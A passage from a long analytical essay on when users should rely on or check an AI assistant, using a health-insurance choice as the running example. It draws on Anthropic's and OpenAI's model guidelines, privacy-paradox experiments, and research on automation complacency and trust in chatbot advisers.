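In both cases the user should make the final decision, as long as they know the figures and the loss is theirs. The accuracy standard concerns what they should believe about the assistant, and the endorsement standard what they do given that belief. Someone who delegates only because they think the assistant never makes mistakes doesn't meet the endorsement standard, since their approval isn't informed. If the plan also covers two children, accuracy should count for more, because the children would bear the consequences of a preference that isn't theirs.

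### When a check is worth making

People rarely have to choose between relying on an assistant completely and not using it. More often they have to decide whether to check a particular claim. Suppose the assistant has found the user's doctor in the insurer's online directory and reports that the plan covers visits to that doctor. The user could phone the doctor's office to confirm it. Four quantities matter:

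- *p* is the chance that the assistant is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that the check reveals the error in time to fix it.
- *L* is the loss if the error goes unnoticed.
- *c* is the cost of the check in time and effort.

Without the call, the user's expected loss is *pL*. With it, they lose *L* only if the assistant is wrong and the call fails to reveal it, but they always pay for the call, so the expected cost is *p*(1−*d*)*L* + *c*. The call is the better choice when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

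*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

A check is worth making when the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that the check catches the error, times the loss it would cause, exceeds the time and effort of checking.

Suppose the assistant has a 5% chance of being wrong about the doctor. The call takes $20 of effort and catches 60% of such errors, because receptionists don't always know. If the user sees this doctor often, an error might cost $2,000, so the call is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $60, which justifies the effort. If the user goes once a year and would lose only $200, the call is worth $6 and isn't worth making. The call is worth making when an error would cost more than about $667.

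A check is worthless if it can't be done in time. If enrolment closes at midnight and the doctor's office is shut, *d* is zero and calling the office can't help, however much is at stake.

Cheap checks are nearly always worth making. If rereading the directory costs ten cents and a mistake would cost $2,000, rereading pays even if it catches only one error in a hundred, since it is then worth a dollar. But it doesn't replace the phone call, because the assistant may misread the same line twice, and rereading won't correct an outdated directory.

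The rule also leaves out false alarms. A receptionist might wrongly tell the user that the office doesn't take the plan, and the user might switch to one that costs $400 more. The assistant is right 95% of the time, so each percentage point in the false alarm rate costs the user about $3.80 on average. The call was worth $40 after deducting the effort, so it is no longer worthwhile if the false alarm rate exceeds about 10%.

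### Where distrust enters the rule

A user's general opinion of AI doesn't change how often the assistant misreads a directory. But the user may know something the assistant doesn't. For example, the doctor may have mentioned that the practice is dropping several insurers next year. That would raise *p* sharply, and the user may give no sign of it other than saying "I don't trust you on this."

The user may also mind a mistake more if an AI makes it, just as some people would rather lose money on their own bet than on a friend's tip. If they would still feel this way after thinking about it, the feeling is a harm to them and should be included in *L*. The table applies the rule to both possibilities, with a check that costs $20 and catches 60% of errors.

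| Situation | Chance the AI is wrong | Loss | Value of the check | Worth $20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user sees the doctor often | 5% | $2,000 | $60 | Yes |
| The user goes once a year | 5% | $200 | $6 | No |
| Once a year, but the practice may be dropping insurers | 20% | $200 | $24 | Yes |
| Once a year, but a $200 error by AI feels as bad as losing $700 | 5% | $700 | $21 | Yes |

The user's behaviour is evidence about the last row. On the earlier figures, the assistant chooses a wrong plan half as often as the user would. Someone who minded an AI's errors more than twice as much as their own would do better to choose alone. If the insurance user weighed this and delegated anyway, they probably mind an AI's errors less than twice as much as their own. In that case, a $200 error feels like $400 at most, the check is worth no more than $12, and they should skip it. This conclusion depends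 on both the user's remark and their request.

Distrust of the company's use of data, or of AI's effects on society, doesn't affect the rule at all.

The hardest quantity to estimate is *p*, because the estimate has to come from the assistant or its maker, and the maker profits when people rely on its product. A company that believed its assistant was wrong 1% of the time, when the true figure was 5%, would value the call at $12 and advise users not to make it. Users' distrust is some protection against this error, since they may check anyway. The third position therefore depends on accurate measurements of how often the assistant is wrong, preferably made by someone other than the maker.

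### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train Claude, describes the character and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. It adopts something close to the endorsement standard. It says Claude should not encourage reliance on itself when this isn't in a person's interest, and it counts reliance as acceptable if it is the kind "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The position changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is bad for them.

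The insurance user hasn't asked to learn about insurance, and "I don't trust AI" doesn't express a wish to become more skilled, so by this test Claude can do the work for them. The statement may mean that the user wouldn't endorse delegating, but Askell and colleagues also warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and they want it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They think excessive caution has real downsides too, so Claude can't assume that handing the decision back is safe.

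One passage from Askell and colleagues gives some support to acting on what users say. They write that Claude should be warier of instructions that unlock behaviour it would normally avoid than of instructions to be more conservative. For example, Claude can obey a request not to swear even if it isn't sure who wrote it, because it would do so for anyone. Users who say they distrust Claude are also asking for caution, if they are asking for anything. But not swearing doesn't inconvenience the user, whereas making them choose their own insurance takes up their evening.

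OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its GPT models should behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company revised it because more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what a user wants. To follow them, GPT should work out who is trying to achieve what, not just read the words literally, according to a Japanese report on the new text, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026).

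OpenAI is warier than Anthropic of predictions about what people would want on reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a passage warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgement in place of the person's. GPT should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and it can raise such points. In one example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. But GPT must not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. Before the revision, OpenAI gave a similar reason for restraint in *our approach to the model spec*. If its models chose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

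So a prediction that the insurance user would regret delegating gives GPT a reason to mention what they might have overlooked, but not to withhold the completed form.

Several of the new defaults bear on this user:

- **Skills.** If a request conflicts with a skill the user wants to learn, GPT should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose between handing over the task and working on it together. It should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, as 日本時事新聞 reports.
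- **Memory.** GPT should keep what a user said separate from what it inferred. The German technology writer Patrick Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, adds that a single request doesn't establish a lasting preference unless the user says so.
- **Conflicts.** A preference that GPT has inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.
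- **Flattery.** GPT may take a particular perspective if a user asks for one, but shouldn't infer that they want it from what they seem to want to hear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

The default on conflicts counts against the second position. The user's request is explicit, while GPT can only infer from their remark that they want to make the final choice themselves, so GPT should follow the request. If the user had written "always let me make the final decision about money", that would be an instruction, and GPT would have to reconcile it with the request. The default on memory limits the first position, because a user who delegates the choice this autumn hasn't asked GPT to make it every autumn. The point about flattery means that GPT shouldn't disparage AI to please someone who distrusts it.

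These are mostly defaults that users can change. OpenAI assigns every principle a level of authority. No instruction in a conversation can override the principles at the top level. Users can override some of the lower ones by asking, and others through context. OpenAI wants to put as many principles as it can at the lowest level, to give users freedom and avoid being overprotective.

In the closest published example to the insurance case, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts both ordering it immediately and flatly refusing as violations, because the first ignores the earlier request and the second gives it too much weight. GPT should instead ask whether the user is making a deliberate exception or would like to wait a little before deciding.

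Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the Spec is that many of its new examples "do not carve reality at its joints". Several considerations point to the same answer in these examples, so neither a model nor a reader learns what to do in a hard case. The lava cake example seems open to this criticism. The user gave an explicit instruction about this kind of purchase, they know whether they are making an exception, and a wrong decision means missing a dessert. The insurance user gave no instruction about insurance, may not know what they would want on reflection, and could lose thousands of dollars. An example like the insurance case would be more useful to anyone training a model.

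Neither company promises that its models behave as described. Askell and colleagues accept that Claude may not always live up to the document, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Whether there is a reflective preference to find

The endorsement standard assumes that there is a fact about what a person would want after careful thought. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden deny this in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that many economists who study people's mistakes picture each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that causes errors. The economist's task is then to remove the errors and recover what the agent inside prefers. Infante and colleagues find no evidence in psychology that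 such an agent exists.

Their argument relies on cases in which context affects a choice without any error in reasoning. A cafeteria customer may pick cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is there. Someone with perfect memory, logic and self-control could do the same, because logic doesn't determine how much anyone should want cake. Correcting the customer's reasoning therefore doesn't make the preference any less dependent on context.

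The insurance user could be in this position. After an hour's careful thought, they might decide that keeping their doctor is worth $400 a year if the assistant mentioned the doctor first, but not if it mentioned the price first. They would have made no mistake in either case, and there may be no further fact about which answer is really theirs. An assistant that claimed to act on the user's reflective preference would then be acting on its own choice of what to mention first.

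This is a serious objection to using reflection to settle close questions of value, but it is much weaker where almost any amount of thought would lead to the same answer. Whatever order they considered the facts in, the user would not be glad to discover in February that the plan excludes their most expensive medicine. The checking rule similarly holds up because it needs only a rough value for *L*. The phone call is worth making whether the user would put the loss of their doctor at $1,000 or $3,000, since both are above the break-even figure of $667. The assistant can therefore rule out what the user would clearly regret and leave the other decisions to them.

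Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that preferences don't capture the content of people's values and that a person's values may have no common scale for trading them off. They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

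Insurance brokers illustrate how this would work. A good broker asks which doctors a client wants to keep, discloses commissions and gives reasons for a recommendation. Brokers owe this to every client, including those who distrust brokers, and they can do it without a theory of the client's deeper wishes. Outsiders can also check whether a broker disclosed a commission much more easily than whether a client would have endorsed the advice on reflection.

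But a role doesn't remove the need to understand the client. A broker has a duty to recommend a suitable plan, and suitability depends on what the client cares about. General-purpose assistants are also too new to have settled standards, and so far the companies that make them write most of the rules. According to Constantin, OpenAI has invited the public to say where they disagree with the balance in its new Spec, but this consultation falls well short of negotiation. Under the Spec, GPT is already supposed to follow relevant professional norms. Such standards could set the minimum that every user gets, while evidence about the particular user determines what the assistant does beyond it.

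### Whether the assistant can simply ask

Often the assistant should ask users what they want instead of guessing. But a question takes time to answer, so the decision to ask should meet a test like the one for checks. Asking is worthwhile when the chance that the answer changes what the assistant does, times the gain from that change, outweighs the time the question takes.

Suppose an assistant is choosing between two health plans, and only the more expensive one, which costs an extra $400 a year, includes the user's doctor. The assistant intends to pick that plan because the user gave the doctor's name. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the user wouldn't pay $400 to keep the doctor, and that such users would pay about $100 on average. Switching would leave them about $300 better off, so asking the user first is worth about 0.3 × $300 = $90, far more than a minute of the user's time.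 If both plans included the doctor, the answer wouldn't affect the choice, and the assistant shouldn't ask.

The same reasoning fits one of OpenAI's examples, reported by Cornelißen, in which an agent that pays bills automatically should stop and ask if the bank details on a bill have changed. Suppose the bill is for $1,000 and the user, when asked, would spot nine frauds in ten. If one ordinary bill in 10,000 is fraudulent, asking about each saves nine cents on average, too little to justify the interruption. If one in twenty bills with changed details is fraudulent, asking about each of those saves $45 on average.

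Asking can also lose the user much more than a minute. If the assistant stops work until it gets an answer, the user might not see the question before enrolment closes, and might go without insurance. If there is a 5% chance of this and it would cost them $3,000 on average, waiting has an expected cost of $150, which is more than the answer is worth. The assistant can avoid most of this cost by finishing the form first and putting the question beside it. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI similarly suggests that GPT should try to answer ambiguous requests in a way that covers each reading.

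The insurance user knows whether they want to keep their doctor and whether a chatbot has misled them before, but not how often this assistant misreads a directory. Asking "Do you trust me to choose?" therefore only gets them to restate their attitude. Their answer can help the assistant understand what they want, but it can't show how much reliance the assistant's accuracy warrants.

Infante and colleagues' objection applies to questions too, because a question's wording may create the preference it seems to reveal. "Would you pay $400 to keep your doctor?" and "Would you give up your doctor to save $400?" describe the same choice but may get different answers. The assistant can reduce the problem by showing both plans' prices and consequences side by side, but it still has to put one plan first, and the order may also affect the answer.

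One question is enough when a single unknown decides the matter, the user knows the answer, and the answer doesn't depend on how the question is worded. The lava cake meets all three conditions. The price of keeping the doctor meets the first two but perhaps not the third. A growing habit of delegating meets none of them, because a user may be content to hand over each decision but unhappy with how much they have handed over in total. In that case, the assistant would do better to ask every few months and include a list of what it has decided for the user since it last asked.

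### One phone call and one question

In the insurance case, the assistant does the same calculations as under the other two positions and adds any check that requires no effort from the user, such as rereading the directory. It then picks the plan that includes the doctor and completes the form for the user to submit.

The only check the assistant asks the user to make is to phone the doctor's office before submitting the form and ask whether it will accept this plan next year. The assistant also asks whether keeping the doctor is worth $400 a year, and offers to change the form if not. It doesn't ask the user to confirm the arithmetic, which the user is less likely to get right than the assistant is.

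A user who had praised AI would get the same form, phone number and question, because the chance of an error and its consequences are the same for both users. For the user who expressed distrust, the assistant adds one sentence inviting them to mention anything that went wrong with AI before or that makes them doubt this recommendation. If they reply that the practice is dropping insurers, the phone call becomes urgent. If they ignore the invitation, they still have a completed form.

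If the office is shut and enrolment closes at midnight, nobody can phone to check the directory. The assistant instead compares how each plan would cover the doctor's bills if the directory is wrong. A third plan might cost $50 more but pay part of the bill for doctors outside its network, reducing a $2,000 loss to $500. With a 5% chance that the directory is wrong, that protection is worth 0.05 × $1,500 = $75, which is more than the extra $50, so the assistant picks the third plan.

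## What research on privacy shows about people who act against their stated views

When the insurance user says they distrust AI and then delegates to it, a designer has to decide whether the statement or the behavior is better evidence of what they value. Researchers have studied this question longest in privacy, where people often say they are concerned about their data but readily give it up. Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, traces the term "privacy paradox" to a 2007 article by Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne, though other researchers had already found the mismatch.

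### The main experiments

*E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, 2001) reports one of the earliest tests. In December 2000, participants, nearly all of them students, came to Humboldt University in Berlin to shop online for a camera or a winter jacket, with a one-in-ten chance of a 60% discount. They first answered questions about their attitudes to privacy and signed a statement about the use of their data. In the harsher of the statement's two versions, the data would go to an anonymous organisation for unknown purposes. An animated shopping bot called Luci then offered them 56 multiple-choice questions, each with a "no answer" button. Some questions had little to do with shopping, such as how photogenic or conceited they thought they were.

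The most privacy-conscious shoppers answered 86% of the questions, only ten percentage points less than the least concerned, which Spiekermann and colleagues found alarming. Concern still made a difference, though later writers often cite the experiment as proof that stated concern means little. Before the questions began, Luci invited shoppers to leave their home address, without giving a reason. The table combines the results for both versions of the privacy statement. "High disclosure" means the top band of an index that gave more weight to an answer if the question seemed intrusive, unimportant or hard to answer.

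| Main worry | Shoppers | Gave home address | High disclosure to Luci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little concern | 42 | 64% | 100% |
| Being identified | 34 | 24% | 97% |
| Being profiled | 45 | 36% | 78% |
| Both | 50 | 26% | 78% |

People who worried about being identified tended to withhold their address but answered Luci freely, while those who worried about profiling were more guarded with Luci. The groups are small, and nobody has explained why shoppers who feared identification gave their address more often under the harsher statement than under the milder one. Still, a designer who knew a shopper's specific worry could have made a fair guess at what that shopper would withhold.

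Norberg and colleagues found that people disclosed more information than they had earlier said they would. This result is harder to dismiss than a gap between behaviour and general concern about privacy, because people's stated intentions were about disclosure itself.

Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, ran a much larger experiment with thousands of Massachusetts Institute of Technology students, as part of a project that gave them digital wallets for Bitcoin. They asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some of them free pizza for sharing them. The offer sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. This is imperfect evidence of how much students value their own privacy, because the addresses belonged to their friends.

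Students' choice of wallet is more informative. Athey and colleagues listed the featured wallets in random order. The order affected which wallet students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. Telling them more about the privacy trade-offs didn't bring their choices closer to those preferences. Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people generally seem unwilling to take "even very small actions" to protect their privacy.

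If people gave up privacy because they had decided what it was worth, their price shouldn't depend on which option they had first. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) tested this in *What Is Privacy Worth?* with 349 women at a shopping centre near Pittsburgh. For completing a survey, most could have either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked purchases to their name. Some of these women received one card and could swap it for the other, which took almost no effort because the cards were within arm's reach. The rest chose from a sheet that described both.

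| How the shopper met the choice | Ended with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Held the anonymous card first | 52% |
| Chose freely, anonymous card listed first | 42% |
| Chose freely, anonymous card listed second | 27% |
| Held the $12 card first | 10% |

Shoppers were five times as likely to end up with the anonymous card if they started with it. Acquisti and colleagues conclude that the rates for the two groups can't both reflect what people truly prefer.

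Some shoppers, however, would make the same choice whichever card they started with. About 10% gave up $2 for anonymity when they began without it, and about 48% took the extra $2 when they began with anonymity. Because shoppers got their first card at random, these figures roughly estimate how many would choose privacy or money regardless of their first card. The other 42% would presumably have kept whichever card they got first. These estimates assume that holding a card never makes anyone like it less. On that assumption, behaviour revealed a stable preference in more than half the shoppers, but nobody could tell from one shopper's choice whether she was among them.

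### Rival explanations

Researchers have offered several explanations for the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. The table lists the different predictions these explanations make.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| People weigh privacy against the reward | Disclosure depends on the size of the reward and the risk, but not on layout or starting point |
| Present bias makes immediate rewards too tempting | People who know this about themselves will pay to commit in advance |
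| People don't know the consequences | Clear information changes their choices, and they will pay to wait for it |
| People have given up trying to control their data | They will protect it if they think protection works |
| General attitudes and specific acts concern different things | Specific worries predict behaviour better than general ones |

**A considered trade-off.** Some commentators take the first explanation to mean that people place little value on privacy and that governments should regulate it less. Solove calls this the "behavior valuation argument", which applies revealed preference to personal data. Some of the evidence fits it. Solove describes a study of Gmail from when Google's software analysed the content of users' emails. People rated the practice 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35% would pay for an email service without it, and half of those would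 pay no more than $15 a year. Disliking something a lot is consistent with being unwilling to pay much to avoid it.

But a considered trade-off can't explain why the starting card mattered so much to the Pittsburgh shoppers. It also doesn't easily explain a German experiment in which two online shops sold the same DVDs. The first asked for customers' monthly income and date of birth, the second for their favourite colour and year of birth. Nearly everyone bought from the first shop when it was a euro cheaper, although 75% said they had a very strong interest in data protection. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reports that buyers showed no preference when the prices were equal. Anyone who placed even a small value on keeping their income private should then have chosen the second shop. Either buyers saw no risk in telling a shop their income or they weren't thinking about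 it.

Present bias and uncertainty are two possible reasons why people act against their stated views on privacy. A person with present bias gives too much weight to an immediate benefit, such as a discount, compared with a harm that may come years later. Uncertainty can lead to the same behaviour without weakness of will, because people who can't tell how likely or serious a harm is may reasonably prefer a benefit they can see. Acquisti and Grossklags (2003) proposed an experiment to separate the possible causes of this behaviour, and more than twenty years later Cofone tested present bias against uncertainty.

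In Cofone's experiment, 357 Americans chose between a $7 Starbucks voucher, which required them to let a promotional website publish their name and favourite drink, and a $5 voucher, which didn't. They could choose immediately or wait a week and receive more information about the website first. Everyone received their voucher at the same time, regardless of when they chose. Waiting cost one group $1, and choosing immediately cost another group $1. People who expected to give in to temptation should have paid to lock in the $5 voucher, while people who were unsure of the risk should have paid to wait.

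Few people paid either to lock in their privacy (12 of 120) or to wait (17 of 118), and the difference could easily be due to chance. Cofone relies more on how people responded to the charges. When timing was free, 22% waited. Charging for delay reduced this to 14%, while charging for an immediate choice raised it to 61%. The larger shift toward waiting is weak evidence of a strong preference for keeping options open, because most people chose immediately when timing was free, so many more could switch to waiting than away from it. Anyone who didn't care about timing would also have waited to save a dollar.

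The results somewhat favour uncertainty as the explanation, but they don't rule out temptation because, as Cofone points out, people who don't recognise their own weakness wouldn't pay to guard against it.

**Ignorance.** People know little about what happens to their data. Cofone cites a survey in which 67% of American adults said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with it. It is less clear whether telling them more would change their behaviour. Both Cofone and Acquisti et al. cite an experiment in which shoppers paid slightly more to buy from websites with better privacy protection, but only when the researchers made the difference easy to see. At MIT, extra information about the trade-offs had no such effect. Solove describes a study of phone apps in which people with technical backgrounds, who understood the risks better than most, were still unwilling to pay for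 privacy.

These findings are compatible if people use a simple comparison at the moment of choice but ignore a longer explanation. Even an expert can't know how thousands of organisations will combine someone's data over the coming decades.

In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) describe people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They consider this "digital resignation" a rational response to surveillance and argue that companies' routine practices encourage it. For example, someone might sign up for a supermarket loyalty card because their bank, phone company and favourite shops already have the same information, so refusing would cost them the discount and protect almost nothing. Solove similarly argues that nobody could keep up with all the policies and settings involved in managing their own privacy.

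Resignation would explain why people who complain about surveillance do so little about it. Acquisti and colleagues suggest how it might also reinforce itself, since people who feel they have less privacy may value it less, give more away and then feel they have even less. Their experiment with shoppers is only a weak analogy, because holding a gift card for two minutes is unlikely to make anyone feel resigned.

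Giving people back control over their data may not reduce how much they disclose. In research that Cofone reviews, people with more control over the publication of their data worried less and were more willing to share sensitive information. So a person may disclose a great deal because they feel they have no control or because they feel they have plenty, and we can't tell which from the amount they disclose.

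Solove thinks there is no privacy paradox for the other explanations to solve. In surveys, people usually say how much they care about privacy in general, without being told what data is involved, who will receive it or what the recipient might do with it. In experiments, they decide whether to give particular data to a particular recipient. Someone who cares a great deal about privacy can still give a shop their address for a dollar because they expect nothing worse than a catalogue, but they wouldn't give it to a stalker for the same amount. Their choice reflects how risky they think this disclosure is, which isn't enough to calculate how much they value privacy.

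People can also value a right they don't use. Someone who publishes their diary online may still value having had the choice and believe that others should be free to keep theirs private.

Solove supports the argument with a study of social media profiles in which the odds of displaying a phone number were three times as high for men as for women. Many of the same users shared their religion, politics or sexual orientation, which most people would call more sensitive. The pattern makes sense if women were trying to avoid unwanted contact. In Spiekermann and colleagues' study, groups of shoppers with different worries withheld different things, which also fits the argument.

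Even when people's stated worry is about a specific act, they sometimes do it anyway. In another study that Solove describes, 87.5% of people who were highly concerned about companies collecting details such as their name and address had signed up for a loyalty card with their real details. Norberg and colleagues found a gap even between what people intended to do and what they did. Solove could reply that people judged each disclosure low-risk at the time, but without an independent measure of perceived risk, that explanation would fit almost any behaviour. Solove accepts that people often make such judgements in a hurry, based on whatever is on their mind.

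The argument therefore shows that we can't conclude someone doesn't value privacy just because they disclosed information for little in return. It doesn't show that people are disclosing what they would want to disclose, because someone whose words and actions are logically consistent can still be making a mistake.

No single explanation accounts for all these results, and different people may disclose for different reasons. Findings also differ on how large the gap is. *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (2015), a literature review, covers studies that found a conflict between attitudes and behaviour and others that challenge its existence. In the research Cofone summarises, general concern weakly predicts whether someone joins a social network and how much they share there. Such concern still has some predictive value, and the shopping-bot results suggest that stated concern predicts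 behaviour better when the question is about the same thing as the behaviour.

### How far relying on AI resembles giving away data

Solove's argument applies here with little change. "I don't trust AI" is a general statement, like "I care about my privacy", while asking an AI to choose a health plan is a specific decision, like giving an address to a shop. The insurance user may distrust AI in general and still see no great risk in letting it compare deductibles, so their request doesn't show that they were insincere or have changed their mind.

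Convenience also affects both kinds of behaviour. If the order of a list can change which digital wallet students adopt, an assistant that is already open on someone's phone will probably get many requests they would otherwise have taken to a broker. A company that treated all those requests as evidence of confidence in its assistant's judgement would overestimate that confidence, because some users would have chosen the assistant only because it was already open.

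People may also use an assistant they distrust because they are resigned to it. If an insurer closed its telephone line and answered customers only through a chatbot, those who distrust the chatbot would have to use it anyway, and after a while they might stop complaining. Both their use and their silence would look like acceptance in the company's data. The insurance user has more choice because they can go to a broker, unless they can't afford the fee.

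One difference is that people find out about some of an assistant's errors, whereas they seldom learn that a company has misused their data, and if they do, they can rarely trace the harm to a particular disclosure. A user who cooks a bad recipe from an assistant finds out that evening. If the assistant chooses a health plan that excludes the user's doctor, the user will get a bill and know that the assistant chose the plan. Someone who has asked for recipes every week for a year, and eaten the results, has therefore shown much more by coming back than someone who has accepted a hundred privacy policies.

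However, this applies to only some errors, because people rarely learn how the plans they rejected would have turned out. A user who overpaid by $400 a year could return satisfied every autumn for ten years, and their repeat use would be about as uninformative as a shopper's use of a loyalty card.

An assistant can also ask users what they meant, which a form or a gift card can't, so its designers have less need to infer the answer from behaviour.

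But conversation also influences people. Luci's customers said they felt personally addressed, and many told her things they had said they preferred to keep private. MIT students gave up private data more easily after receiving reassuring but irrelevant information. An assistant that responds to distrust with a friendly paragraph about its commitment to accuracy might likewise lead users to rely on it more without giving them any reason to. If the company treated that extra reliance as evidence of what users want, it would be measuring the effect of its own reassurance.

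The most important difference is that relying on an assistant may improve the decision itself. In the privacy experiments, people give up one thing to get another. Giving up email addresses doesn't change the quality of the pizza they get in return, and no measurement could show whether anonymity was worth $2 to a Pittsburgh shopper. But when someone doubts an assistant's competence, that competence also determines whether they benefit from relying on it.

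When users distrust an assistant's competence, the choice between their words and their behaviour matters less than it does for privacy, because a designer can measure the assistant's accuracy instead. The privacy research applies most directly when users distrust a company's handling of data. In the Annenberg survey, heavy AI users worried about their data as much as people who hadn't used AI in the past month. Given the results of the privacy experiments, their heavy use doesn't show that the worry is unimportant to them.

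### What can be inferred from behaviour

A request to delegate supports only the conclusion that, at that moment, the user preferred delegating over the alternatives they had in mind. An assistant can act on that preference, but it can't infer from it that the user trusts AI or has stopped minding what they complained about.

An assistant would be just as wrong to conclude that the user's words reveal their real values and their behaviour is a lapse. Solove quotes Acquisti and other researchers as finding that people "often have little sense" of how much they like things, and this seems to be true of privacy too. But the instruction "Don't put my home address on anything until I've chosen" is a better guide to what the user wants than "I worry about privacy", even if the user has typed their address into many other forms.

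Behaviour is better evidence of what people want when it stays the same after the designer changes something that shouldn't matter. A company could borrow the gift-card method to find out how many users want an assistant to choose for them. Half would see a form with the assistant's plan already selected and a button for choosing their own. The other half would see an empty form with a button that asks the assistant to choose. Suppose 90% of the first group keep the assistant's plan and 50% of the second group ask for one. Then roughly half of users want the assistant to choose whichever form they see, a tenth want to choose for themselves, and the other 40% follow the default, so the company couldn't fairly say that they prefer to delegate.

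The insurance user typed their request, so they probably belong with the people who would ask from an empty form. They also attached a list of their medicines, and the privacy research gives the assistant good reason to interpret that narrowly. The user shared the list to get a suitable plan, so the assistant can use it to compare prices but shouldn't take it as permission to keep the list for later conversations or pass it to an insurer the user hasn't chosen.

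## Whether reliance is a considered choice or a lapse of attention

A user who asks an assistant to choose their health insurance may have thought about it and decided to delegate, or may have stopped thinking about it. The request looks the same either way. A designer has good reason to respect a considered decision to delegate, even when the user also says they distrust AI. A lapse of attention is much weaker evidence of what the user wants, because the user would probably act differently if somebody pointed it out. Psychologists were studying such lapses in pilots and control-room operators long before chatbots existed.

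### Automation complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate calls for. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a laboratory experiment that produced it. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges for faults, and they had to step in whenever the system missed one. The gauges showed 16 faults every ten minutes. For some participants, the system caught the same number in each ten-minute period, either 14 or 9. For others, it alternated between the two.

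After about 20 minutes, participants with the steady system noticed far fewer failures than participants whose system kept changing. People who had only the gauges to watch noticed nearly all the failures with either system. So the failures were easy to see, but people with other work to do had stopped looking for them.

The lapse develops in four steps:

1. A person has several tasks and can't attend to all of them at once.
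2. One task is automated and its record looks steady, so checking it rarely reveals anything new.
3. The person checks it less often and spends the time on tasks that obviously need them.
4. The system fails between checks. If nobody tells the person, its record still looks good to them, and they check even less.

Each step is reasonable until the checks become too rare. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency, since someone who checks exactly as often as they should will still miss a few. To show complacency, a researcher has to know how often the person should have checked. Under the rule described earlier, people should skip any check that takes more time or effort than it is likely to save.

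Automation bias is a similar problem in how people use advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, describe two forms. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. The insurance user might not notice that a plan excludes the local hospital. In a commission error, a person follows bad advice despite evidence against it. The user might enroll in the recommended plan even though the insurer's directory, open on the same screen, doesn't list their doctor. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and bias affect experts as well as beginners, that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent bias. A designer therefore can't assume that experienced users have learned to avoid either.

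Lee and See argue in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because workload, time and people's confidence in their own abilities also matter. Reliance also affects trust, since people who never use a system see little of how it performs.

The research on complacency applies most directly to people who supervise an AI agent through a long task, much as pilots watch their instruments for hours. A chatbot user usually reads one answer at a time, and may read it carefully and still be unable to tell whether it is any good.

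### Four experiments with good and bad advisers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to stop following a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot and answered those again.

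The chatbot argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback), and others didn't. The table shows how many participants adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation, by its record in the first four.

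| Experiment | Feedback | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 (420 students) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

The figures for the third experiment come only from participants who had full conversations. Others saw just a one-line message giving the chatbot's answer.

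Participants who got feedback followed the chatbot much less if it had been wrong before. Without feedback, its record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. So 67% of the people whose chatbot had a perfect record until then gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. Feedback had taught them to trust a good adviser, and that trust left them worse off when its advice was wrong.

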